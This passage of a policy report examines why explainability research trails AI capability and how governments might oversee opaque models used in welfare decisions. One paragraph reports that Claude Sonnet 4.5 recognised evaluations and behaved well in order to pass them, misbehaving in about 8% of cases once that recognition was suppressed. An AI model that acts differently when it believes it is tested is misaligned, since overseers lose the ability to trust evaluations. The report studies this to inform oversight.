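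Validation took much longer. Bilodeau and colleagues showed only in 2022 that SHAP did about as well as guessing at predicting what a small change in a variable would do. Researchers still very rarely test explanations on claimants, officials and judges, and criticism has done little to change this. Suh and colleagues found that only 11 of the 253 papers they read cited Miller, Howe and Sonenberg's 2017 complaint that researchers were building explanations for themselves. Five of those 11 included no evaluation with people, about the same proportion as in the rest of the sample.

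Agencies have also been slow to use the tools available to them. The French family benefits fund had a readable formula by 2011 but did not publish the weights of a current model until January 2026, a 15-year delay that was not due to any limits in the science. Rotterdam had a script for checking whether its model over-selected certain groups but never ran it. Businesses don't seem to be hurrying either. In a survey by Stanford HAI and the consulting firm McKinsey, 36% of organisations considered explainability a relevant risk in 2025, down from 40% a year earlier, and 23% were working to reduce that risk, down from 26%. The survey covered business leaders, so it is only indirect evidence about governments.

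Researchers do not yet know how to fully explain the output of language models. American federal agencies were already using these models in 2023, but the best published methods still only trace how a model produced the next word of a short text. No method yet explains why a one-page summary of a case file left something out. The lag is therefore at least three years, and nobody knows when it will end.

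### The most capable models researchers have interpreted

Researchers often develop a method on a small model before trying it on a large one, so the models they can interpret might also lag behind the best models available. Companies seldom publish the size of their commercial models, but the models' capabilities are easier to compare. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), produced by the research organisation Epoch AI, combines 37 benchmarks into one scale. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, scores 130 and GPT-5, from August 2025, scores 150. According to Epoch AI, the best score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024.

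In 2023, Google DeepMind researchers made an early attempt to explain a large model, Chinchilla, which has 70 billion weights. After months of intensive work, they found a group of components that seemed to handle one task. When the format of the task changed slightly, those components performed worse, so other parts of the model must have been involved. Hendrycks and Hiscott, two critics of this kind of research, recount the episode in AI Frontiers' *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025).

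Anthropic used sparse autoencoders to find more than 30 million concepts in Claude 3 Sonnet, a medium-sized commercial model. Dario Amodei, the company's chief executive, gives that figure in *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025) and estimates that even a small model may contain a billion concepts or more. If so, the researchers found about 3% of them at best.

When Anthropic published its attribution graphs for Claude 3.5 Haiku in March 2025, the leading model was Gemini 2.5 Pro, which scored almost 145 on the Epoch Capabilities Index. If Haiku scored no higher than its larger relative, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, at 130, it was about 15 points or more behind the frontier. Fifteen points is about a year's progress at the current rate. Even on Haiku, the method usually failed to give a satisfying account of how the model produced its output.

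A cruder technique has been used on a frontier model without delay. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) describes how Anthropic applied it to Claude Sonnet 4.5 before the model's release. The rate of misbehaviour in the company's existing tests had unexpectedly dropped to 0%, because the model had become much better at recognising a test and was choosing the most ethical action in order to pass. Anthropic's interpretability researchers identified a pattern in the network's internal numbers that went with recognising a test, and subtracted it while the model was running. The model then misbehaved in roughly 8% of cases.

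Researchers can therefore test the influence of one suspected concept on a brand-new model, but they were about a year behind in tracing the steps that led a model to produce a word. No one can yet give a near-complete account of how any large model works, including older ones. The 15 points only date the gap, because a capability score doesn't measure how hard a model is to interpret.

Outside researchers need a model's weights to use most of these techniques, which usually limits them to models with downloadable weights. Epoch AI found that since January 2026 the best of these have trailed the best closed models by an average of four months. A university or audit office with enough staff could therefore study a nearly up-to-date model, but its findings might not apply to the closed model that a welfare office rents.

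### Explainability's share of research

The broadest count of papers comes from the Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), a project at Georgetown's CSET that uses a trained classifier to sort research articles by subject. ETO's *Still a drop in the bucket* counted about 45,000 English-language articles on AI safety from 2018 to 2023, roughly 2% of all AI research. ETO gives no separate figure for explainability, though people sometimes quote the 2% in arguments about it. ETO's definition of safety includes security and related concerns, and the classifier may miss explainability papers unrelated to safety.

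ETO lists 11,829 AI safety articles with American authors from 2019 to 2024, or 21% of the world total, which implies about 56,000 worldwide. Over the same six years, researchers published more than 130,000 articles on large language models, according to ETO's *Announcing Updates to the Research Almanac*, and the field grew by 886%. Some articles will appear in both counts.

Stanford HAI's narrower count is more useful here. It searched six leading AI conferences by keyword and found 393 papers on transparency and explainability in 2023, 355 in 2024 and 405 in 2025, a rise of only 3% in two years. Three of those conferences, ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS, accepted 6,619 papers on all subjects in 2023 and 12,249 in 2025, an increase of 85%. If the other three grew at a similar rate, explainability's share of the papers fell by more than two fifths.

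The totals for the three conferences come from *How much of ML research is about AI safety*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong. The post used a language model to classify all 55,794 papers that the conferences accepted from 2019 onwards, using only their titles and abstracts. The model classed 657 papers, or 1.2%, as interpretability research related to AI safety. It put traditional explainable AI in a different category, with work on truthfulness and reliability, so the 1.2% leaves out much of the research on models with named variables.

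Safety papers of all kinds rose from 1.5% of the total in 2023 to 8.3% in 2026, and interpretability is the largest topic among them. Research on how language models work internally may therefore make up a growing share of research even as the share for explainability as a whole shrinks. Neither count can confirm this, because Stanford does not separate the two kinds of research and the post's main tables do not give yearly figures for interpretability.

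The number of papers on explainability is a poor guide to how well governments can explain their models. One careful experiment with benefit claimants would be more useful to a welfare agency than a hundred new ways to calculate an attribution, but it would barely change the number of papers.

### Amodei's forecast

The best-known estimate of the lag is Amodei's. In April 2025, he wrote that he would bet strongly on interpretability becoming a reliable way to diagnose problems in even very advanced models, a "true 'MRI for AI'", within five to ten years (2030 to 2035). He also thought that AI systems equivalent to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" could arrive as soon as 2026 or 2027. These dates imply a lag of three to nine years.

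Policy writers have repeated these numbers. The Federation of American Scientists' *Accelerating AI Interpretability To Promote U.S. Technological Leadership*, a memo urging the American government to fund the field, attributes the estimate of five to ten years to "AI companies". It cites only Amodei's essay for this, so the estimate still rests on one person's judgement. For the arrival of human-level systems by 2027, the memo relies on another forecast.

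Amodei knows the research well, but he also has a stake in how people see it. He wrote that Anthropic would try to make interpretability a commercial advantage, and he used the race between interpretability and capability to argue for limits on chip exports to China, which he thought could gain one or two years. Both arguments are strongest if the problem is urgent and solvable.

It is too early to judge the forecast for 2030 to 2035. Amodei's prediction about a country of geniuses is hard to check at any date because there is no agreed test for it. If the current trend continued, the best ECI score would be between 165 and 170 in late 2026, but no score on that index corresponds to his description.

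He also set Anthropic a much earlier goal, that interpretability should be able to "reliably detect most model problems" by 2027. There has been some progress. In an exercise that Amodei describes, one group deliberately gave a model a flaw and several other groups tried to find it. More than one succeeded, some of them using interpretability tools. The Sonnet 4.5 tests came later and involved a model that the company was about to release.

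In both cases, however, the researchers had reason to suspect a fault before they looked. Finding a suspected fault is much easier than finding most of the faults in a model that seems to work. None of the methods in the previous section comes near the goal. Anthropic would also find it hard to show that it had succeeded, since nobody knows how many problems a real model has. Researchers could plant 50 faults and count how many an auditor finds, but planted faults may be easier to find than natural ones.

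Even if Anthropic met its goal on time, governments would still have a problem, because the check-up that Amodei has in mind would reveal general tendencies, such as deceiving or seeking power, rather than errors in particular documents. The claimant whose hospital stay is missing from a summary needs to know about that omission, which even an honest model could have made.

### The case that a full explanation will never come

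Hendrycks and Hiscott doubt that mechanistic interpretability will ever catch up with model development. They compare a neural network to a living organism or to the weather, which meteorologists forecast without tracking individual molecules. In such systems, they argue, many weak interactions produce behaviour that nobody can infer from the parts.

Hendrycks and Hiscott also argue that an explanation short enough for a person to use has to leave something out. The weights of an advanced model fill terabytes, while a usable explanation is perhaps a paragraph long, or less than a kilobyte. If a paragraph captured everything the model did, its developer could probably replace the model with something far smaller. Rudin similarly says of black boxes in general that a completely faithful explanation would make the original model unnecessary. Hendrycks and Hiscott expect a shorter description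 to leave out the unusual cases, where mistakes are most likely. A claimant who missed her appointments because she was in hospital may well be one of those cases.

Several explainability methods looked promising and then failed a simple check. Saliency maps highlight the parts of an image that supposedly influenced a classifier. In a 2020 test, researchers replaced layers of the network with random values and the maps hardly changed, so they could not have shown much of what the network had learned. In 2021, researchers found a neuron in the language model BERT that seemed to respond to one clear pattern, but the pattern vanished when they tried a different set of sentences. In March 2025, Google DeepMind cut back its work on sparse autoencoders, which had done worse than a simple baseline at spotting harmful intent in users' requests.

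This is a good case against expecting a complete account of a large model. It is a weaker case against expecting answers to narrow questions, because someone can learn whether a claimant's birthplace affects her summaries without describing the whole network. Hendrycks and Hiscott also wrote that the returns from interpretability had been "roughly nonexistent", a claim that became harder to defend after the Sonnet 4.5 tests later that year. They could fairly reply that those tests support their recommendation to study patterns of activity across many neurons instead of tracing individual components, since the Anthropic team did something very similar. Hendrycks has worked on that approach, so he isn't a neutral judge of it.

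### Google DeepMind's change of plan

Neel Nanda, who helped found the field of mechanistic interpretability and runs the team working on it at Google DeepMind, has reached a similar conclusion. The podcast host Robert Wiblin, introducing an interview with him recorded in July 2025, reported that Nanda now thought the most ambitious version of the field's project was probably dead. At the end of that year, Nanda, Engels and colleagues announced that the team had stopped trying to reverse-engineer whole networks. They wrote that this goal still felt "far out of reach", though they could not rule it out and did not ask everyone else to give up on it.

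The team attributes what went wrong to measurement. It spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders and judged its progress by how accurately they reproduced a network's internal numbers while using few concepts at a time. The scores improved, but nobody knew what a given score meant for understanding the model. The researchers learned far more when they made predictions that could fail. For example, they expected a classifier built from readable concepts to handle unfamiliar data better than an ordinary one, but it mostly did not.

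Researchers who have turned to pragmatic interpretability now begin with a "proxy task", an objective test that would show progress towards the real goal, and use the simplest method that passes it. *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (Nanda, 2025) gave the Sonnet 4.5 tests as an example, because simple steering had worked better there than more complex methods. *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025* (2025) estimated that the equivalent of 30 to 60 full-time researchers were doing this kind of work.

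The change has critics. One commenter on the announcement argued that major discoveries usually come from curiosity, and that Newton and Darwin could not have said in advance what their theories would be good for. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap*, a later post, accepts that the approach is appealing but calls it "quietly broken". The post describes the older research as a slow bet on understanding that will eventually prove useful in ways nobody can specify beforehand. That may be true, and a team that only backs work with visible results could miss such a discovery. But nobody can say when the benefits would arrive, so a government cannot plan around them.

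A pragmatic tool could reach auditors sooner because it comes with a test they can repeat, though it would also do less for them. Auditors can confirm a suspicion about a model by subtracting a concept and watching the model's behaviour change, but this doesn't tell them the reasons for a decision.

### If AI systems do the research

AI systems might close the gap by doing interpretability research themselves, and they already do part of it. Amodei wrote that Anthropic used an AI system to interpret and label the concepts in a network, and that the company was looking for ways to automate the search for connections between them. A single model may contain millions of these connections, and researchers had found only a small number by hand.

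The newest evidence is about AI research in general. METR, an organisation that evaluates advanced AI models, published an assessment of Anthropic on 5 November 2026. According to a summary by Globaia, METR saw no clear bottleneck in algorithms, computing power or data over the next 12 months, and saw a significant risk of even faster progress. The assessment covered only one company, METR's estimate was subjective, and Anthropic did not make public most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

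Using AI to speed up interpretability research would not necessarily help it catch up, because AI can also speed up model development. Suppose that, at today's pace, a reliable method for inspecting models is 7.5 years away and the models that most need inspecting are 2.5 years away. If AI makes both kinds of research three times as fast, the method arrives in 2.5 years and the models in ten months. The gap shrinks from five years to 20 months, but researchers will still have done only a third of the work on the method when the models arrive. Interpretability research would have to speed up three times as much as model development for the method and the models to arrive together.

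Automation could narrow the lag if interpretability has more routine work for machines to take over than model development does. Labelling millions of concepts is routine, but finding out whether the labels and explanations are right is harder. Nanda, Engels and colleagues warn that researchers in this field easily fool themselves, and an AI system that produces a thousand plausible explanations overnight would give them many more chances to do so. Part of the checking could also be automated, since a program can suppress a concept, run the model again and record whether the output changed. An audit office would need to be able to repeat those checks to avoid relying on one black box's unverified explanation of another.

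## Why has explainability research trailed?

France's family benefits fund kept a readable formula secret for years, while Anthropic could not fully explain its own language model. A single cause is unlikely to account for both failures. The main possible causes are the lack of an agreed way to score explanations, weak commercial demand, academic incentives, closed models and undemanding buyers.

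### No agreed right answer

Developers train a language model by having it predict the next fragment of a text and comparing the prediction with the real text. Because the text contains the right answer, nobody has to grade the predictions, and developers can train the model more by adding computing power. Many of the shared tests also come with recorded correct answers, so a company can find out within hours whether a change to its model helped.

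Researchers have no record of a model's true reasons to check explanations against, such as why it left a hospital stay out of a claimant's summary. They therefore score explanations by indirect measures, and these conflict, as they did for both Shapley values and chains of thought. A better score may also mean little, as Google DeepMind's team found with sparse autoencoders.

Tests on people are more informative than benchmarks but slower. A developer can rerun a benchmark of 1,000 questions after every change. An agency comparing ten versions of a letter, with 400 claimants for each, would need 4,000 claimants and months to collect their replies.

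More money and computing power improve models much more reliably than they improve explanations. DARPA writes in *AI Forge*, a 2026 research agenda, that interpretability methods do not currently scale because they depend on experts analysing each case separately. It also warns that automating the work could produce explanations that read well but misrepresent how the model works.

The contrast between measuring capability and measuring explainability is less sharp than it looks. In *Where Can Federal AI R&D Funding Go the Furthest*, his testimony to a committee of the US House of Representatives, Watney (2023) complained that AI companies publicise the benchmarks on which their models do well and sometimes create new ones. Some questions about explanations also have right answers. An analyst can rerun a set of boosted trees with a corrected address to see whether the output changes, or plant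 a fault in a model and see whether an auditor finds it.

The lack of a right answer can explain why nobody has a full account of a language model, but not why Rotterdam never ran its own script to check whether the welfare model over-selected certain groups.

### What the market pays for

In *AI Forge* (2026), a 1 June statement introducing its new research programme, DARPA described many of the most important AI problems in national security as underexplored because they "lack immediate commercial applications" and are not private industry's main focus.

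The statement is good evidence of what officials believe, but weak evidence of what companies spend on interpretability. It contains no spending figures, and it covers control of AI systems and resistance to attack as well as interpretability. DARPA was also launching a programme whose justification depends on the claim. The word "immediate" matters too, because DARPA hopes that companies will invest once publicly funded research has made these problems less risky to work on.

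Watney, who co-founded the innovation policy think tank Institute for Progress, had made a broader version of the argument in 2023. He called the imbalance a market failure because private companies naturally spend more time looking for commercial uses than trying to understand how their models reach decisions.

Suppose the vendor of a benefits model could spend £300,000 on explanations that would help 2,000 honest claimants correct their records. The claimants would get most of the benefit, but they are not the vendor's customers and cannot take their claims to an agency with better software. The agency might save some staff time on appeals, but unless it saved at least £300,000 or somebody required the explanations, it would have little financial reason to pay for them.

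But companies do invest in interpretability. Anthropic and Google DeepMind produced much of the research on language models described earlier, and Dario Amodei hoped to turn interpretability into a commercial advantage for Anthropic. The start-up Goodfire has built a business on mechanistic interpretability and works with biomedical organisations. In *AI Dominance Requires Interpretability and Standards for Transparency and Security* (Bau, McGrath and colleagues, 2025), Goodfire co-founder Tom McGrath and three other researchers set out the commercial case for interpretability. They compare the field to biochemistry, which let drug companies design medicines instead of relying on guesswork.

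Explainability research can uncover knowledge that a laboratory would pay for. Researchers extracted concepts that were new to top chess players from the network of AlphaZero, a program that plays chess better than any person, and taught them to grandmasters. Scientists have also found tens of thousands of concepts inside Evo 2, a model of genetic sequences, and are searching them for new biology.

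These customers want to improve a model or learn from it, and nobody in these examples is selling to claimants who want to challenge one. In their interviews, Bhatt and colleagues similarly found that most explanations went to engineers. Judging by the survey from Stanford HAI and McKinsey, businesses in general do not seem eager to buy more.

The commercial argument, as DARPA and Watney put it, is therefore too broad. Companies have reasons to fund explanations for developers and scientists, but much weaker reasons to fund them for outsiders. The evidence for even this narrower claim is mostly examples, because companies' spending on interpretability is hard to separate from their other research spending.

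### What researchers get credit for

Academic incentives may also have favored developing new explanation methods over testing whether existing ones help officials. A computer scientist can devise a new way to calculate attributions and test it on public datasets within months. An experiment with benefits officials might take two years and show only that an existing method doesn't help, which is useful to an agency but harder to present as a discovery.

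Most papers on explanation methods include no test on people, which could mean that researchers chose not to run such tests or that they wanted to and could not. To test explanations on officials, a university needs an agency's permission, its staff's time, and realistic case files that do not expose private data. Online volunteers are cheaper and easier to find.

DARPA's earlier Explainable AI programme suggests that funders can get user tests by asking for them, so academia's preference for novelty is not decisive by itself. The programme's teams worked largely in universities, under the usual academic incentives, but DARPA paid them to test their systems on people, which they did on a large scale.

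DARPA's programme was less successful at reaching the people who would use explanations in their work. DARPA asked for tests on users but did not require those users to be benefits officials or judges, and hardly any of the experiments involved people in comparable professions.

### Who can look inside

Most leading AI companies do not release their models' weights. The National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF) was created to widen access for researchers. Its developers point out that customers of services such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini can send and receive text but cannot observe or alter the computation in between.

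Bau and colleagues argue that this restriction has already distorted the research. They considered OpenAI's reasoning models better than R1, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released later. But in March 2025 they reported that research on how reasoning models work internally concentrated on R1, because outsiders could inspect it.

NDIF sends the researcher's program to the model, so the model never has to leave its owner's computers. A researcher could use it to study, for example, how a model reacts to the word "evasive" in a case file.

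1. NDIF keeps a large model running on shared computers, where many researchers can use it at once.
2. The researcher writes a short program with a software library called NNsight. The program might copy the numbers in layer 20 when the model reads "evasive", or subtract a pattern from them.
3. NDIF runs the program inside the model's computation, at the layer the researcher chose.
4. The researcher receives the copied numbers, or the altered summary, but never the weights.

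The owner can monitor what researchers do and limit how much they download, which makes the model harder to copy. Universities also do not have to buy the machines needed to run it. The US National Science Foundation (NSF) paid for the system with a $9 million grant, according to Northeastern University's *National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF) to advance the science of AI*. Northeastern, which leads the project, announced it in May 2024. NDIF also uses a national pool of computing resources for researchers, according to NSF's *NAIRR at 2 years*, so its total public support is greater than the grant.

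So far the fabric has solved the problem of expensive hardware better than the problem of secrecy. *NNsight and NDIF* (2024), the paper on the system, concerns open-weight models, which anyone with enough computing power could already download. Bau and colleagues want American companies to offer their closed models on similar terms, under a standard developed at the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). They have an interest in the outcome, since Bau directs NDIF, McGrath's company sells interpretability work, and their first recommendation is sustained funding for projects such as NDIF. Their technical point does not depend on that interest, but a company would still have to trust the fabric with its models, which are its most valuable property.

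Limited access to models does not seem to be the main reason explainability research has trailed. The best downloadable models are only a few months behind the best closed ones, and OpenAI has released a downloadable reasoning model, GPT-OSS-120B. Yet no outside group has produced a near-complete account of how any large open model works, and Anthropic has not produced one for its own models despite having full access to them.

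Access matters much more to someone who wants to examine a particular government system. The journalists who studied Rotterdam's welfare model needed nearly two years to get it, and then tested it with existing methods.

### What agencies asked for

A government that buys a model can refuse to pay unless the vendor explains how it works. Public officials in Houston and Wisconsin instead accepted scores from vendors that kept their methods secret, and then had to go to court to defend using them.

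Such cases reach judges and journalists because something went wrong, so they can't show how often agencies ask for explanations and get them. Some indirect evidence suggests that opacity has not put buyers off. The Federation of American Scientists, a policy organisation, quotes a 2021 warning from the US National Security Commission on AI that leaders will not adopt AI systems, and operators will not use them, if the systems are unpredictable in ways that can do serious harm. American agencies still reported far more uses of AI for 2025 than for 2024. The commission was not necessarily wrong, since many of those uses carry little risk and an opaque system can still be reliable, but vendors could clearly sell to government without first solving the black box problem.

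Trade secrecy explains less than the American court cases suggest. The French family benefits fund, France Travail and Idaho's officials all had the information needed for an explanation and chose to withhold it. The fund and Idaho released it only when someone forced them to, and France Travail never did.

American lenders are the most useful comparison because they use some of the same kinds of models as benefits agencies. The law has long required them to tell applicants why they were refused. The reasons they give are imperfect, but lenders did not wait for researchers to agree on the best explanation method. Amsterdam was also able to choose a model whose curves people could read once it decided that readability mattered. This removed the difficulty of explaining a score, though it did not make the results fair.

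### Where the public money has gone

Public funders could make up for weak demand, and the American government has paid for some relevant research since DARPA's Explainable AI programme ended in 2021. NDIF received $9 million in 2024. *UMD Researcher Helps Lay the Mathematical Foundation* (Ventsias, 2026) reported in October 2026 that the Defense Department had awarded $7.5 million over five years to a team led by Rutgers University. The award averages $1.5 million a year, shared among five universities.

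The Rutgers team wants to combine machine learning with rule-based reasoning, in which a program reaches its conclusions by explicit logical steps that someone can inspect. It is not trying to explain the language models that agencies already use. The team plans to test its software on autonomous systems and emergency response. DARPA announced a related programme, CLARA, in February 2026. *AI assurance the aim of new DARPA program* (Daigle, 2026) reports that the agency wants systems whose answers come with logical proofs, because it considers the usual practice of attaching reasoning software to a language model too weak. If this research succeeds, it could spare governments some of the work of explaining black boxes afterwards.

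Some programmes with similar aims fund evaluations of reliability rather than research into explainability. Kitware's *Guaranteeing Foundation Models for High-Stakes Settings* (2025) describes a $3.7 million DARPA contract to evaluate when AI systems are reliable. An auditor would welcome such measurements, but they could show that a model works 95% of the time without revealing why it failed in the other 5%.

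The government spends far more on using AI than these awards provide for explaining it. The Department of Energy gave $159 million to 12 projects that apply AI and advanced computing to science, as ExecutiveGov's *DOE Awards $159M to 12 Genesis Mission Phase II Projects* reported in October 2026. The average project will receive about $13 million, more than NSF's whole grant for NDIF.

Watney told Congress in 2023 that private companies worldwide were spending hundreds of billions of dollars on AI. Even $100 billion is about 11,000 times the NDIF grant. The comparison is crude because it sets one grant against a whole industry, and the industry total includes whatever companies spend on interpretability. Britain's AI Security Institute and private foundations also support interpretability research, so the American awards are only part of the public and charitable funding.

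Watney wanted an effort on the scale of the Human Genome Project to map the inner workings of advanced models, and nothing described here comes close. It is less certain that a lack of money caused the lag, because funded research has had mixed results. DARPA's Explainable AI programme, for example, found no method that suited every user. More money would almost certainly allow more experiments with officials, because recruiting people mainly takes time and money, but it might not produce a correct explanation of a language model if nobody knows how to recognise one.

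### AI Forge

The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 devotes one sentence to a programme for developing interpretability. DARPA was to lead the programme with NSF and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, and the work was also to cover AI control and resistance to attack. The resulting programme, AI Forge, was announced almost a year later.

DARPA and its partners chose the research problems at a workshop in January 2026 with eight leading AI companies and the chief AI officers of more than 15 defence and intelligence agencies. Universities do the research, and the companies are supposed to contribute expertise, models and computing power. Other government sponsors include the Army, the Navy, the Air Force and Cyber Command.

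The first agenda had 15 problems, including five on interpretability:

- finding which internal mechanisms cause a model's behaviour, so that people can predict and audit it;
- tracing a failure that appears only after a long series of interactions, without access to the model's internals;
- producing explanations automatically for different kinds of user, and checking that they are faithful;
- reconstructing why an AI agent, a system that plans and takes actions by itself, did what it did;
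- judging scientific results from AI systems that know more than the human experts.

An agency that rents a model would benefit most from research on tracing failures from outside the model. DARPA wants tools that keep verifiable records of what a system did, so that people can find the cause of an error and decide who was responsible. A tribunal considering an official's use of a misleading summary needs such a record too. Solving one of the problems listed under AI control might help auditors just as much, by giving them a reliable account of which model is running, which parts of it came from people or from other AI systems, and what has changed since the last version.

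In *AI Forge Program* (2026), a request for information from universities, DARPA expected to make several awards a year, each worth between $750,000 and $3 million or more and lasting up to a year. The first round had a lower limit of $1.5 million, which included salaries and overheads but not computing costs, according to *About AI Forge* by GovSignals, the company that operates the programme's website.

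If DARPA made six awards a year at the $1.5 million limit, it would spend $9 million annually, the same as the entire NDIF grant. That money would have to cover every field in the programme. If it were split equally among the original three, interpretability would receive $3 million a year. Six is a guess at what "several" means, and later awards could be larger.

Universities were interested, and DARPA received nearly 130 responses to its request. GovSignals' *AI Forge* showed that the first round of applications had closed by late August 2026, but it still listed no active projects. GovSignals later published the problems for a second round in *Accelerating AI breakthroughs for national security*, where it also listed no awards and promised a new schedule for 23 October. DARPA may have chosen winners without listing them, but even so, it is too early for the programme to have produced results.

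The second round has nine problems in four fields, and only two concern interpretability: predicting failures and establishing what caused them. The evaluation of scientific results has moved to a new field called AI assurance. DARPA may have combined several of the earlier problems, so the change does not necessarily mean less money for interpretability.

DARPA is offering AI companies greater credibility in national security and the help of university researchers, which suggests that it does not expect customers alone to make this research worthwhile for them. It is less clear whether the researchers will be able to examine the internals of the companies' models. For the first round, GovSignals tells applicants to estimate how much cloud computing or how many "model credits" they need, and it mentions no access to closed weights. If credits buy only the ordinary service, a team could study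 a commercial model's behaviour from outside but not trace its internal computations.

AI Forge will not test explanations on claimants or judges unless it changes direction. DARPA designed it for operators, the people who use AI in military and intelligence work, and for officials who decide whether a system is ready to use. An operator needs to know quickly whether to trust an output or stop the system, while a claimant may spend weeks on an appeal and needs to know which record to dispute. Projects last only 12 months, and the rules bar non-academic federal agencies from taking part, so the Social Security Administration, for example, could not join a project to try out explanations on its own staff.

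The results could still reach oversight bodies indirectly. DARPA wants the researchers to release their work under permissive open-source licences, so an audit office could adapt a tool that traces failures. The office would have to pay to turn a military prototype into a tool that works on benefit files.

None of the awards described here sets out to produce explanations for a court, an audit office, a legislature or a person affected by a decision. NDIF serves researchers, Kitware measures reliability, and the Rutgers project is developing mathematical foundations. NSF does expect NDIF to work with public interest technology groups, some of which might take up a claimant's case.

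### Paying for explanations before anyone can measure them

In its 2025 memo, the Federation of American Scientists proposed that the White House make interpretability a strategic priority in the national plan for AI research. The budget office could then tell agencies to align their spending requests with the plan, and Congress would decide how much to provide. The memo gives no target amount.

It suggests several ways to spend the money besides ordinary grants. One is an advance market commitment, a promise to buy a product if someone develops it. Governments can use this to create demand where the market offers too little, as it does for explanations for outsiders. But the buyer has to specify the product in advance. An agency could promise to pay for a tool that finds at least 40 of 50 faults planted in a model, but it could hardly do the same for "a faithful explanation of any summary",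 because it would not know when a company had delivered one.

The memo also recommends research agreements between agencies, AI companies and interpretability specialists. Government experts would attack a system to find weaknesses that matter for national security, and the specialists would look inside the model for the cause and try to fix it. This avoids part of the measurement problem, because the team can repeat the attack to check whether the weakness is gone. But like AI Forge, these agreements are designed to make systems safer for the government to use, so a claimant would benefit only by chance.

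The Federation's purchasing proposal is the most relevant to ordinary government decisions. It would have agencies count a lack of understanding of how a system works as a cost when they compare bids for high-stakes uses. Suppose one company offers a readable fraud model for $10 million and another offers an opaque one for $9 million. If the agency adds $2 million to the second bid for the risk of errors it cannot trace, the readable model becomes the cheaper option.

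The Federation admits that this preference requires ranking systems by interpretability, and that such a ranking is currently hard to define. It thinks standard measures may be premature and would ask NIST to start developing them. That caution is justified for language models, because a vendor could win the preference with long, fluent chains of thought that leave out what influenced the answer.

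An agency can act now on models with named variables. It can distinguish a points score from 500 boosted trees without a new standard, and it can require a copy of the model and the ability to rerun it with altered records. The size of the penalty for a model that is hard to read would still be a matter of judgement, since $2 million has no more scientific basis than $500,000. A high penalty could lead an agency to buy a readable model that makes more mistakes.

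### How the causes rank

The ranking of causes depends on the type of model. For models with named variables, the best-supported cause is weak demand for explanations from the governments that use them. The formulas in France and Idaho were readable without any explainability research, and lenders with similar models have long given reasons because the law requires it. Banks and welfare offices differ in many ways, so the comparison is not a controlled experiment, but it is the closest thing to evidence of what happens when explanations are required.

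For language models, the evidence is strongest for technical difficulty as the cause of the lag. The leading companies have had access to their own models, skilled staff, ample computing power and some commercial motive, yet they still cannot reliably explain how a model produced a one-page summary. Researchers at Google DeepMind attribute their false start to poor measures of progress. Greater demand from agencies would not remove the technical difficulty, though it might persuade more people to work on it.

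Limited access is the next cause for both types. It clearly delays outside scrutiny of particular systems, as it did in Rotterdam, but it is not the main reason the science is behind, because researchers have made only modest progress even on open models.

The commercial cause ranks below access because its supporters offer little data on spending. It is plausible for explanations aimed at claimants and courts, but the companies' own research teams are evidence against any broader version. The shortage of public money ranks about equally with the commercial cause. Public awards are small compared with industry spending, but nobody can say how much faster the research would have gone with larger ones.

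Academic incentives are the proposed cause with the weakest evidence. Researchers rarely test explanations on officials, but nobody has shown whether this is because journals prefer new methods or because officials are expensive and hard to recruit.

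## Can a government oversee a system that nobody can explain?

Nobody knows when researchers will be able to explain the language models that agencies already use. Three policies for the meantime have serious defenders. A government could refuse to base important decisions on any model that people cannot interpret, accept such models if they pass tests, or concentrate on strengthening the courts, auditors and managers who are supposed to correct mistakes.

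### Use only models that people can read

Busuioc argues that algorithms behind high-stakes decisions about individuals should be neither secret nor uninterpretable. Public officials have a duty to give reasons, and she thinks they cannot pass it on to a supplier. She supports certification, independent testing, audit trails and impact assessments, but considers them insufficient because none of them explains why a particular decision was made. Someone who has lost a benefit needs that explanation to argue that the agency got their case wrong.

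Opacity also makes a model harder for people to supervise. An official who cannot tell what a score is based on has few grounds for overruling it, and her oversight may become what Busuioc calls a "hollow check".

For a benefits risk score, this policy may sacrifice little accuracy if Rudin is right that readable models can predict about as well from tables of records. It could sacrifice far more in a public hospital, where a neural network may spot tumours in scans that no points score could find. Busuioc objects to black boxes "especially when interpretable alternatives are available", which suggests a weaker objection in cases like this. A readable model can still produce bad decisions, as Idaho's budget formula did.

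### Test the results instead

The philosopher Alex John London argued in 2019 that evidence of accuracy should count for more than an explanation in medical AI, partly because medicine's theories about why treatments work are often incomplete or wrong. Doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it relieved pain, and they still prescribe lithium without a full account of how it steadies mood. They had good reason to, because experience and trials showed that patients did better.

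A benefits agency that took this view would publish how many errors its model finds compared with random checks, how many honest people it delays, and how both figures vary between groups. The approach is attractive for language models because an agency can test one today, without waiting for interpretability research.

Good tests take a lot of work, though. Suppose an agency wants to show that its summaries omit a decisive fact in fewer than one file in 1,000. If the true rate were exactly one in 1,000, the chance of checking n files and finding no omission would be

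(1 − 0.001)ⁿ

which falls below 5% at about 3,000 files. At half an hour a file, the checks would take 1,500 hours, or most of a working year for one employee. The agency would have to repeat them when the supplier changed the model.

The agency must also decide what counts as a good result, and reasonable measures can conflict. In this invented example, claims from younger people contain errors more often.

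| | Younger claimants | Older claimants |
|---|---|---|
| Claims | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Claims with an error | 400 | 100 |
| Claims the model flags | 480 | 120 |
| Flagged claims with an error | 240 (50%) | 60 (50%) |
| Share of all errors found | 60% | 60% |
| Error-free claims flagged | 240 of 600 (40%) | 60 of 900 (7%) |

A flag is equally reliable in both groups, and the model finds the same share of errors in each. Yet a younger person with a correct claim is six times as likely to face a check. The last row follows from the others by arithmetic:

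share of error-free claims flagged = r × (1 − p)/p × e/(1 − e)

where r is the share of errors found, p is the share of flags that are right and e is the share of claims with an error. If e differs between groups, an imperfect model that finds any errors cannot equalise all three rates. Busuioc describes a similar conflict over COMPAS, whose critics and makers relied on incompatible definitions of fairness. She regards the choice between such definitions as political. A test can show what each choice would mean for claimants, but a minister or legislature still has to make it.

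### Where the comparison with medicines breaks down

Suppose 700 of 1,000 patients recover after taking a drug, and 600 of 1,000 similar patients recover after taking a placebo. The trial shows that the drug raises the recovery rate by ten percentage points, but nobody can say which of the 700 would have recovered anyway. A doctor treating the next patient doesn't need to know, because the drug still gives that patient a better chance of recovery.

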